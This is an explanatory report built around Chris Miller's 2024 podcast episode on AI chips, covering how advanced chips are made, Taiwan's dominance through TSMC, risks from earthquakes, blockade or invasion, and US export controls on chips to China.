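# Chris Miller on the vulnerability of AI chips: the 2024 Your Undivided Attention episode and its argument

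## The episode, and how an AI chip is made

*Chips Are the Future of AI. They’re Also Incredibly Vulnerable* is a 45-minute interview with Chris Miller, an American historian who writes about the politics of computer chips. It came out on 29 March 2024 as episode 86 of *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin co-host. The podcast belongs to the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that works on the social effects of technology.

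A chip, or semiconductor, is a piece of silicon with tiny electrical circuits that compute or store data. An AI chip is a data-centre processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that trains or runs AI models. People in the field call the computing power these chips supply "compute". The Center for Humane Technology sums up the episode in one claim, that beneath the contest to release more powerful AI models, companies and states are competing to secure the hardware.

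In EconoFact's February 2025 interview *On the Economics, Geopolitics and Technological Challenges of AI*, Miller explained why AI needs so much hardware. To train a large language model, a company runs most of the text on the internet through its chips to find patterns, which takes a huge amount of computation. Answering users' questions takes further computation, especially with "reasoning" models that work through a problem before they reply. Sales figures support the Center's claim as far as companies are concerned. Nvidia, the American firm that leads in AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres.

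Miller is a professor at the Fletcher School, the school of international affairs at Tufts University, and a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. He came to chips from Russian history. The biography that the chip-design company Arm published with its interview of him lists a Yale doctorate and three earlier books on Soviet and Russian policy. *Chip War* (2022), the *Financial Times* business book of the year, grew out of the question of why the Soviet armed forces could not keep up with the American ones by the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union had matched the United States in nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and it had good physicists and a huge defence budget. Miller's explanation, given in *Chris Miller, Author of “Chip War”*, a podcast interview from about 2023 by the investment firm Sixth Street, is that computing power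 had become the decisive component of military systems. The book tells the history of the chip industry and argues that control over computing power has shaped which countries hold the military and economic advantage. Miller based it on company archives and interviews with engineers, executives and officials.

The Center's page has a summary of the episode, a correction and a reading list. This report takes the details of Miller's reasoning from his other interviews and a lecture, most of them from 2023 to 2026.

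### From four transistors to 336 billion

The correction concerns the number of transistors on a chip. Transistors are the on-off switches that make up a chip's circuits, and a chip with more of them can do more computing. The first chip sold commercially had four. Nvidia's H100, the latest one available when the episode came out, has 80 billion.

Doubling four transistors 34 times gives about 69 billion, a little short of the H100's total. The first commercial chips went on sale in the early 1960s, so the count has doubled roughly every 21 months for some 60 years.

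This pace is known as Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Fairchild Semiconductor and later of Intel, wrote in *Electronics* magazine that the number of transistors per chip was doubling about once a year. He predicted that this would continue until 1975, when a chip would hold 65,000. Miller told Sixth Street that the number has kept doubling every year or two since. Moore also expected the average cost of a transistor to fall as chips held more of them. Miller said this decline in cost stopped around 2018, and by some estimates the cost has begun to rise slightly. Chips are still improving, but fewer firms can afford to keep pace.

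The Center's correction also mentions Blackwell, a chip with 208 billion transistors that Nvidia had announced but not yet shipped. Nvidia has since replaced it at the top of its range with Rubin, which has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). The Vera Rubin platform, which combines the Rubin GPU with a new Nvidia central processor, generated $20 billion in revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

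Rubin has a little over four times as many transistors as the H100, so the count has doubled twice more. WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU* describes Rubin as two pieces of silicon, or dies, that work as one chip. Each die holds about 168 billion transistors, so only about one of those doublings came from fitting more transistors onto a die, and the other came from joining two dies.

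### From a design to a working server

An AI chip begins as a design. Nobody can place billions of transistors by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation, software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a detailed layout and checks it for errors. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the market for this software. Miller gives Lynn Conway much of the credit for the shift away from manual design. Conway, a computer architect, came to Silicon Valley after IBM fired her and was shocked to find engineers still designing chips by hand.

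American firms also dominate the design of the chips themselves. Nvidia started out in video games. In the 2000s it realised that displaying images on a screen used mathematics close to that of AI, and it invested early in software that made its gaming chips easy to use for AI work. *AI Chip Sales*, a running count by the research institute Epoch AI, tracks the five largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Together they account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, and all are American except Huawei, which is Chinese.

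Nvidia has no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms in factories called fabs. A fab uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, in a step called lithography. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Visible light has a wavelength of several hundred nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), which is far too long to print transistors smaller than a virus. The most advanced fabs therefore use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

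To produce that light, the machine drops a tiny ball of tin through a vacuum and hits it with a very powerful laser. The tin explodes into a plasma that Miller describes as forty times hotter than the surface of the sun, and the plasma emits light at the right wavelength. A set of extraordinarily flat mirrors collects the light and directs it to the wafer, where it forms the pattern by altering a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. Other machines then etch away silicon along the pattern or add material a few atoms thick, and the fab repeats the cycle for each layer. In another podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Chris Miller on the History of Semiconductors, TSMC, and the CHIPS Act*, Miller said an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, and in many cases several thousand.

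ASML, of the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines. Miller says the science came out of nuclear weapons research, where an experiment has to work a few times. Making it work a million times a day, as a fab requires, took thirty years. An EUV machine may have a million components, and if each of them failed even once a year, the machine would never run. When Miller spoke to Sixth Street, one machine cost around $150 million and filled three or four Boeing 747s, and ASML had sold only slightly more than a hundred. ASML also depends on sole suppliers, including the German company that makes the laser, which has 457,000 components.

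One company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), does most of the fabrication. It held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), citing the research firm TrendForce. Samsung of South Korea came next with 5.9% and SMIC of China had 5.4%, as Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reported from the same data. TSMC already dominated the market when the episode came out, and its lead has grown since. In the second quarter of 2024 it had 62% and Samsung had 11.5%, according to TrendForce figures in Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Leads Foundry Market with 62% Share in Q2*.

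Those percentages cover foundry work on all chips, including simple ones for cars and household appliances, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. TSMC does have some competition in the most advanced manufacturing. Intel and Samsung both had products on the market in early 2026 from their "2-nanometre" processes, the newest generation, while TSMC's first was due only in the third quarter, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those products were processors for laptops and phones. An AI GPU is far larger, which makes it more likely that a stray defect will ruin it, so success with smaller chips is weak evidence that a foundry could take over Nvidia's orders.

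A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. Memory makers therefore stack memory chips and sell the stacks as high-bandwidth memory, which sits right beside the processor. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of it. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Miller told EconoFact that leading AI companies had struggled for a couple of years to get enough of this memory and enough GPUs.

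The next step is packaging, which joins the processor dies and the memory into a single unit. Packaging used to be a minor finishing step, but AI chip designers now use it to get around a physical limit. Each of Rubin's two dies is already as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so the designers could add transistors only by adding a die. TSMC does the packaging as well, so Nvidia relies on the company at two stages of production. TSMC's process, called CoWoS-L, sets the dies and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring.

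Server builders then mount the finished units on circuit boards and fit them into racks with power, cooling and networking. Many more companies do this work than the earlier steps. Nvidia (2026) counted hundreds of partners for Vera Rubin in more than 350 factories and 30 countries, though 150 were in Taiwan. The system builders listed in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* include Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese, and the American firms Dell, HPE and Supermicro. Foxconn is the largest of the Taiwanese builders, but its customers could switch to another company.

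### Why so few firms can do it

The obvious reason so few companies make advanced chips is that only a tiny number can afford a fab. Miller puts the price of a new one at $20 billion in some interviews and $25 billion in others, and calls it "arguably the most expensive factory in human history". In the industry's early days, Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, bought lenses for his lithography equipment from a local camera shop. Miller finds it almost impossible to imagine a new manufacturer today without government backing.

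Miller told Hear This Idea that a doctorate in materials science teaches the principles, but people learn how to mass-produce a chip, or one of the special chemicals it needs, only by working for a company that already does it. So a new competitor generally needs a founder from inside the industry who can also raise a great deal of capital. Miller does see newcomers in chip design, where capital costs are lowest, and a few in photoresists.

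The Soviet Union's experience shows that money and science are not enough to build a competitive chip industry. The country made its first integrated circuit only two years after the Americans and invested heavily. But its leaders told engineers to copy Western chips, and because of Moore's law, a copy that took five years to perfect was badly out of date by the time it was ready. Soviet factories also had no large consumer market to sell to and could buy components only from a few allies, such as East Germany and Hungary. They had to spend more than their Western rivals and had far fewer sales over which to spread the expense.

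Until the 1980s nearly every chip company both designed and manufactured its products. Morris Chang, whom Texas Instruments had passed over for chief executive, founded TSMC in 1987 to manufacture chips that other companies designed, with what Miller calls essentially a blank cheque from Taiwan's government. Because it could serve many designers at once, TSMC could make more chips than any company that made only its own. The high volume spread the cost of the fabs and gave TSMC's engineers more production to learn from, so their processes became both better and cheaper. Designers like Nvidia could grow without paying for a fab. Over time, suppliers of chemicals and materials gathered around the fabs in Taiwan, along with the technicians who repair the tools, and Miller thinks the industry would now be very difficult to move.

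Miller argues that big shifts in technology unseat dominant firms. His example is Intel, which lost ground in data centres when the work moved to GPUs. He says manufacturing has had no comparable upheaval, since fabs still work in the same basic way as in 1960, with vastly better tools. But Miller also told Sixth Street that Intel had grown complacent and repeatedly missed its deadlines for new technologies, which suggests that a leader can also lose its place through its own mistakes.

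### The comparison with oil

EconoFact asked Miller whether chips are to this century what oil was to the last. He thought the comparison was fair for two reasons. Computing is now in almost everything, from dishwashers to medical devices, much as energy was in the industrial age. Chip production is also concentrated, even more than oil production. Saudi Arabia produces 10% or 15% of the world's oil, he said, while Taiwan produces 99% of the GPUs that make AI possible.

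The two figures are not quite alike, because Saudi Arabia's share is of a whole commodity and Taiwan's is of one stage in making one type of chip. Taiwan's figure also leaves out AI processors that are not GPUs, such as those that SMIC makes for Huawei in China. Nor can Taiwan produce a GPU from its own resources in the way that Saudi Arabia can pump oil. But the comparison understates how hard it would be to replace a supplier. A refinery that loses one supplier can usually buy similar oil from another, though it may cost more. Nvidia could not simply hand its designs to a different foundry, because engineers fit a design to one foundry's process and would have to rework much of it for another.

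Miller returned to this mutual dependence in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University on 26 February 2026, which Regan (2026) reported in *Chips and Chokepoints*. He said that no country can produce even "a moderately advanced chip on its own". The United States has the largest share of the industry but still depends on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical links. China, the world's largest manufacturer, holds only a small part of the chain. SMIC's sales are consistent with this, since a country may own fabs and still need foreign machines, materials or software to run them. Miller uses the term "chokepoints" for steps controlled by so few suppliers that production further along stops if one of them fails or refuses to sell.

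## What could cut off the supply, and why Taiwan matters most

A shock can stop a fab for a few days or put it out of action for years. Stocks of finished chips and some overtime can make up for lost days, but not for a lost site, because a new one takes years to build. TSMC began work on its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production only at the end of 2024, even though it was using a process it had already perfected in Taiwan.

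The natural disasters and supply shocks since the episode came out have all been relatively mild. They show how well the industry copes with interruptions, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if it lost its supply from Taiwan.

### The shocks since 2024

On 3 April 2024, five days after the episode, the strongest earthquake in at least 25 years struck Taiwan. TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). The buildings held, the power stayed on and the EUV machines were undamaged, though TSMC had to scrap some half-finished wafers. It estimated its loss at NT$3 billion, or $92.4 million, according to Reuters' *TSMC estimates losses of $92.4 million due to Taiwan earthquake* (2024). The loss reduced the quarter's gross margin,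 the share of revenue left after production costs, by about half a percentage point.

The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker than the one the previous April (magnitude 6.4, against 7.2) but cost TSMC more. It struck close to the fabs in southern Taiwan, while the earlier one was off the east coast. TSMC (2025) put the loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, a little under 2% of that month's revenue, and left its forecast for the year unchanged. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* estimates that between 10,000 and 20,000 wafers may have been in the affected machines. TSMC makes about 37,000 wafers a day.

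Hurricane Helene halted production at a choke point outside Taiwan. Mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. The two mining companies there, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, stopped work on 26 September 2024 as the storm approached, and floods then cut the town's roads and power. Sibelco found only minor damage to its plant and was producing again about two weeks later. Its customers had stocks to draw on, and the chip shortage some commentators feared did not happen.

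The longest test began at the end of February 2026 with the war in Iran. Iranian strikes on a Qatari gas plant and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about 30% of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool chips during production. A physicist told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon would also work but might cost 10,000 times as much. The United States had sold its federal helium reserve in 2024.

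Taiwan looked badly exposed because it bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. But on its April earnings call (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), TSMC said it had several suppliers and a safety stock, and expected no near-term effect on its operations. Ten weeks into the disruption, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data reported by Wang (2026) in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

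The helium shortage continued. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) described it as a crisis in October, and one American chipmaker, Polar Semiconductor, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. But a chemist who spoke to Marketplace in November had heard of no chip plant shutting down. TSMC's accounts are better evidence. Its revenue rose 12% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $40.2 billion, and its gross margin also rose, which would be hard to explain if a lack of helium had been slowing its fabs.

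Chipmakers probably withstood the helium disruption because two-thirds of the world's supply comes from elsewhere and they could afford to outbid other users. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected the disruption to cost it about half a percentage point of margin in each remaining quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, buyers couldn't replace the lost chips at any price, because no other region has the capacity to sell.

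### A major earthquake

Regan reported that Miller, in his February 2026 lecture, named a devastating earthquake in Taiwan as a continuing danger to the world's chip supply. Such an earthquake would have to wreck TSMC's clean rooms or the machines inside them, which the last two did not do. TSMC would then need new equipment from ASML and other foreign toolmakers, along with their engineers to install it. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC warned that a prolonged disruption could reduce its capacity and cause it to lose important customers.

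TSMC makes its 2-nanometre chips at Hsinchu in the north and Kaohsiung in the south, so one earthquake is unlikely to destroy both sites. But its 3-nanometre chips, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, depend heavily on Tainan, near the centre of the January 2025 earthquake. These chips brought in 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A very severe earthquake near Tainan could therefore harm the supply of AI chips more than Tainan's share of TSMC's total capacity would suggest.

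### A blockade

A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy and generates roughly half its electricity from liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is hard to store. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026) put the reserve at 11 days, rising to 14 from 2027. TSMC uses almost 10% of the island's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

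The government would probably keep the fabs running as long as it could. Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) expects Taiwan to protect chipmaking at first and shift the shortage onto households and less valuable industries. If Taiwan halved its use of gas, 11 days of supply would last 22. It also holds about 40 days of coal, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*. These reserves would keep the fabs running for weeks, perhaps a couple of months. Oxford Economics thinks chip production would inevitably fall in a long disruption, according to the summary in Asia Business Daily's *Prolonged Iran War Could Lead to Power Shortages*.

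Qatar had supplied about a third of Taiwan's LNG before the Iran war, but by early May Taiwan had still had no electricity shortage because it found other sellers. That would not work in a blockade, when a navy could turn back every tanker. Taiwan plans to raise the American share of its LNG from about 10% in 2025 to 25% by 2029, which would help in another Gulf crisis but not in a blockade. Chen Chung-hsien, a senior Taiwanese energy official, acknowledged the problem in Taipei Times (2026), saying that any strategic reserve would require a way to bring in supplies even during hostilities with China.

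Besides energy, the fabs need imported chemicals, gases and spare parts, and a blockade would keep TSMC from replenishing its safety stocks. It might also stop finished chips from leaving. A looser quarantine, in which China inspected ships but let most of them through, would do less damage, though shipping companies and insurers might still choose to stay away.

### An invasion

Miller put the chance of a military confrontation over Taiwan at 20% in an interview with UnHerd (2023). This figure is a historian's judgement. A confrontation could also fall well short of an invasion.

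If China seized the fabs, it would probably struggle to run the most advanced ones. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, parts and software. China would also need TSMC's engineers to stay and cooperate.

Foreign governments and companies have considered ways to stop Taiwan's fabs from running after an invasion. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, recounts reports from May 2024 that ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely and that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risk. The United States has looked at evacuating TSMC's engineers, and an American army journal has published a proposal to bomb the fabs. Kumar compares this with Britain's attack on the French fleet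 in 1940, which kept the ships out of German hands.

The fabs would still have some value to China, whose engineers could study the machines and might restart some older production lines that do not use EUV. The outcome for Nvidia and its customers would be much the same whether China ran the fabs, failed to run them or found them in ruins.

### What a cut-off would cost

Published estimates of the economic cost differ largely because they cover different events. In 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or any military response. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war involving the United States would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade would cost about 5% of world output in the first year. The war figure includes the missing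 chips, the collapse of trade between the main powers, disrupted shipping and a financial shock. None of these estimates measures the cost of losing the fabs alone.

To illustrate the effect on AI with invented numbers, suppose the world's data centres hold 20 million AI chips and companies add 10 million a year, 90% of them from Taiwan. If Taiwan's output stopped, companies would add only 1 million the following year, bringing the total to 21 million instead of 30 million. If Taiwan's share were 99%, Miller's figure, the total would be 20.1 million.

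Companies could therefore keep running their existing AI models and training new ones on the chips they had. But their computing power would grow more slowly, and the loss would be larger than the number of missing chips suggests, because new chips are faster than old ones. If each new chip did the work of two existing ones, the world's computing power would double in a normal year. With 90% of the new supply gone, it would rise by 10%. It would not grow at all if breakdowns put more than a tenth of the installed chips out of use each year.

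Chips already in warehouses or on their way to customers would reduce the shortage for the first few months. After that, the gap would widen for as long as the fabs stayed shut. In the simple version of the example, which ignores faster chips and breakdowns, the world would have 23 million chips after three years instead of 50 million. Demand for computing would presumably keep rising, so companies that already owned chips could charge much more for their use.

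### The silicon shield

Some people in Taiwan see this dependence as a "silicon shield". They argue that China will hesitate to attack the island because its own economy needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them even more. Lin Chia-lung, Taiwan's foreign minister, appealed to the American interest in a *Foreign Affairs* article in November 2026, calling Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in the AI contest with China. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that the US State Department replied by praising Taiwan's technology and democracy and welcoming TSMC's American investment.

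The two halves of the argument can work against each other. The more the American AI industry relies on Taiwan, the more an attack would hurt China's main rival. American limits on chip sales to China also reduce what China would lose from an attack. China's claim to Taiwan is far older than TSMC, so a government that went to war over it might accept losing the fabs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* accepts that a conflict would threaten American AI, but recommends that Washington use that risk in diplomacy by making the business case for stability to Beijing as well as at home.

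Lyle Goldstein, an American security analyst, objects to the shield from the American side. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) welcomes TSMC's factories in Arizona but warns that the investment may come to look like a large bribe, meant to give Washington a stake in protecting Taiwan. He argues that guarding TSMC's fabs does not justify fighting a nuclear-armed China in its own neighbourhood. His argument is about what the United States should do, and it leaves open whether an American president would stay out while the country's largest technology companies lost their supply of chips. The shield depends on what Beijing expects that president to do.

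Goldstein's worry is also nearly the opposite of one many Taiwanese have. They fear that fabs in Arizona will weaken the shield by giving Americans less reason to defend the island, as Miller explained to Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) in *Chris Miller and Marshall Kosloff on the Abundance Agenda's Implications*. The Taiwanese fear seems better founded in the long run, since a country with its own supply has less to lose. For now, TSMC helps preserve the shield by starting each new generation of chips in Taiwan, so that the fabs can work closely with its researchers.

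Glenn Tiffert, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks Taiwan should not rely so much on one industry. He advised it to keep resources for other industries and to expand chip production with trusted partners abroad, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026).

### Building fabs elsewhere

In the same February 2025 interview with Frazier and colleagues, Miller called the United States "horrifically unprepared" for a supply crisis over Taiwan. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had already set aside $39 billion for chip manufacturing, including up to $6.6 billion in grants for TSMC's Arizona site. Miller called the law "a down payment" in a 2025 speech reported in Vanderbilt University's *The next great power struggle*. He described the Arizona plant as medium-sized, one among many that TSMC runs, and far too small to meet American needs if Taiwan were lost.

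The plans have grown since then. In January 2026, the United States and Taiwan agreed terms under which Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American technology production, and Taiwan's government would provide a further $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, Washington capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. In July, TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was adding $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the new money would pay for at least four more plants but gave no schedule.

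Production lags well behind these investments. The first Arizona fab makes chips of the 4-nanometre generation, including Nvidia's Blackwell. The second fab's building is finished, but volume production of 3-nanometre chips will not begin there until the second half of 2027. TSMC also plans to bring its 2-nanometre process to Arizona, sooner than it first intended. But it is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, so the American share of its output may rise more slowly than one would expect from the investment figures.

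Making chips abroad also costs more. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to take two to three percentage points off its gross margin at first and three to four later. The company can easily afford this while its margin is above 60%, and for its customers the expense is a form of insurance. Marshall Kosloff, who took part in the interview with Miller, argued that the United States needs to bring home only enough chipmaking to get through a crisis. That amount depends on which chips the country would need most and how long Taiwan's fabs would be out of action.

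Packaging is the most immediate gap. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan to be joined to their memory. TSMC's new American investment includes packaging plants, but in July 2026 Wei said packaging capacity was already tight enough to limit his customers' growth. He welcomed competition from EMIB-T, a rival method developed by Intel. Until Arizona's wafers can be made into finished processors outside Taiwan, a blockade of the island would interrupt the supply of those processors too.

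## How states use chips against each other

A government whose companies control a choke point can cut off a rival by forbidding those companies to sell to it. The United States has done this to China since October 2022 through export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before it sells listed goods or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licence applications. China has responded with its own controls on rare earths and other minerals.

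### How the controls work

The American rules cover finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory, the machines and software for making advanced chips, and foundry work for Chinese designers. The rules need to cover both chips and machines, because China could otherwise keep buying chips from Nvidia or buy the machines and make its own.

The main test for finished chips is a score called total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China. A lower limit applies to chips that fit a lot of computing into a small area, which stops designers from avoiding the rule by splitting one large processor into several small ones. IFP, a Washington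 think tank, calculated that the B30A, a reduced version of Blackwell proposed for the Chinese market, would exceed the limits more than 18 times over.

American law would not normally stop a Taiwanese company from selling to a Chinese one, but the foreign direct product rule extends it to chips made abroad if the maker used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Almost every advanced fab does, so the rule reaches almost every advanced chip. Washington also needs its allies to restrict lithography machines. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 it has required licences for the better machines of the previous type, which use deep ultraviolet light.

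### The rules when the episode appeared

Washington issued the first broad controls a few days after *Chip War* was published. They surprised many people. Miller gave three reasons for them in a 2023 interview, Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*. Washington was worried about China's intentions towards Taiwan over the next decade and had few other ways to slow China's military. Some Chinese chip firms, such as the memory maker YMTC, were using imported tools to catch up. And only threatening controls looked pointless after the threat of sanctions had failed to stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

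Miller did not expect the controls to stop China's military modernisation. He compared weapons to cars, which contain mostly simple chips and a few sophisticated ones that provide the most valuable features. Many of the best chips are in the networks and data centres that guide a missile. Engineers can usually design around a missing part, but each substitution worsens performance, power use or reliability.

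The 2022 rules restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection on the H100 and sold this version in China as the H800. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, which ended those sales. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20, which has a performance score of about 2,400.

In March 2024, Chinese companies could buy the H20 but not the H100. They could still order chips of their own design from TSMC if the chips stayed under the limits, and they could rent time on restricted chips in other countries' data centres. Miller had told Noahpinion that American policy was in a "sweet spot" because the controls were probably slowing China, while China still thought it best to spend billions of dollars a year on American chips. He advised against major expansions of the controls for now, though he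 expected BIS to keep updating the rules as Chinese buyers found ways round them.

### Looser sales, then tighter rules

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May, after protests from industry and allies, that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

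Policy on Nvidia's sales to China swung more sharply. In April 2025 the administration required a licence even for the H20, and that summer it agreed to grant some. In December it announced that it would allow sales of the H200, an upgraded H100 with more memory. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 by promising to review applications case by case for chips up to about the H200's performance. The government also had the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that it could charge a 25% tariff.

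This was a large concession. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, two generations behind Rubin, but IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used Hopper chips in December 2025. In a later analysis, IFP (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips Chinese factories could make that year.

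Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but far fewer chips arrived than Washington had allowed because Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, pending Chinese approval. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

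By then BIS had announced its biggest tightening of the controls in years. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting round them by using data centres in third countries. Since 19 November, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance (about 760 H100s). Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned, and it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

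The same rule also stops TSMC from clearing affected Chinese customers' advanced chip designs itself. BIS already told foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI processor, but TSMC could overcome that presumption by checking the design's computing power and other features. TSMC has now halted these customers' orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they get an American licence, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times that cited two people familiar with the matter. The customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips if the designs do not need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips use processes of 7 nanometres or smaller.

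### China's supply of computing power

Supporters of the controls argue that a country with less compute will train weaker AI models, run fewer copies of them and have less to offer its armed forces. Politicians in both American parties agree. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that losing the AI race was not an option. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

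China has much less compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates from 2026, both measured in equivalent H100s. One researcher counted chips and capacity rented abroad and got about 2.7 million. Another estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need for their work and got about 2.8 million. The second method involves a lot of guesswork, and the researcher who used it warned that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Even so, the gap is clear, since Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

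The gap will widen unless China's supply grows very fast. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. IFP's comparison with the H200 implies that Chinese factories could make the equivalent of only about 250,000 H200s in 2026.

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The 910C, its leading model in 2025, has roughly four-fifths of the H100's speed on paper, but Nvidia was already selling its newer Blackwell chips by then. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910-series chips that year. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* judged this too few to train models at the largest scale, because many developers shared the supply and the chips tended to have defects. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory has probably also limited production. Some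 Chinese designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the November rule, which suggests that Chinese fabs could not yet match TSMC's service.

Lithography is a large part of the problem. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV by exposing each layer several times on older machines, but this takes longer and produces more defects. Miller told Noahpinion that China had almost no chance of obtaining EUV machines through third countries, since ASML makes only dozens of advanced machines a year for a handful of customers and keeps staff on site. He thought copying an EUV machine would be easier than inventing one, but that making the copy reliable enough for a fab would still be extremely hard. Even if China produced a full set of advanced tools within five years, he said, it would remain well behind, because Western toolmakers would have advanced further too.

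China has made some progress since. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

The gap in AI models is smaller than the gap in compute. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model alarmed American investors in January 2025, trained it on H800s, which the first version of the rules had allowed. Developers can also learn from published research and use their chips more efficiently. A shortage of compute may affect how many users a company can serve and how many experiments it can run more than it affects the quality of its best model. There is much less public evidence of the effect on China's military.

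### How much gets through

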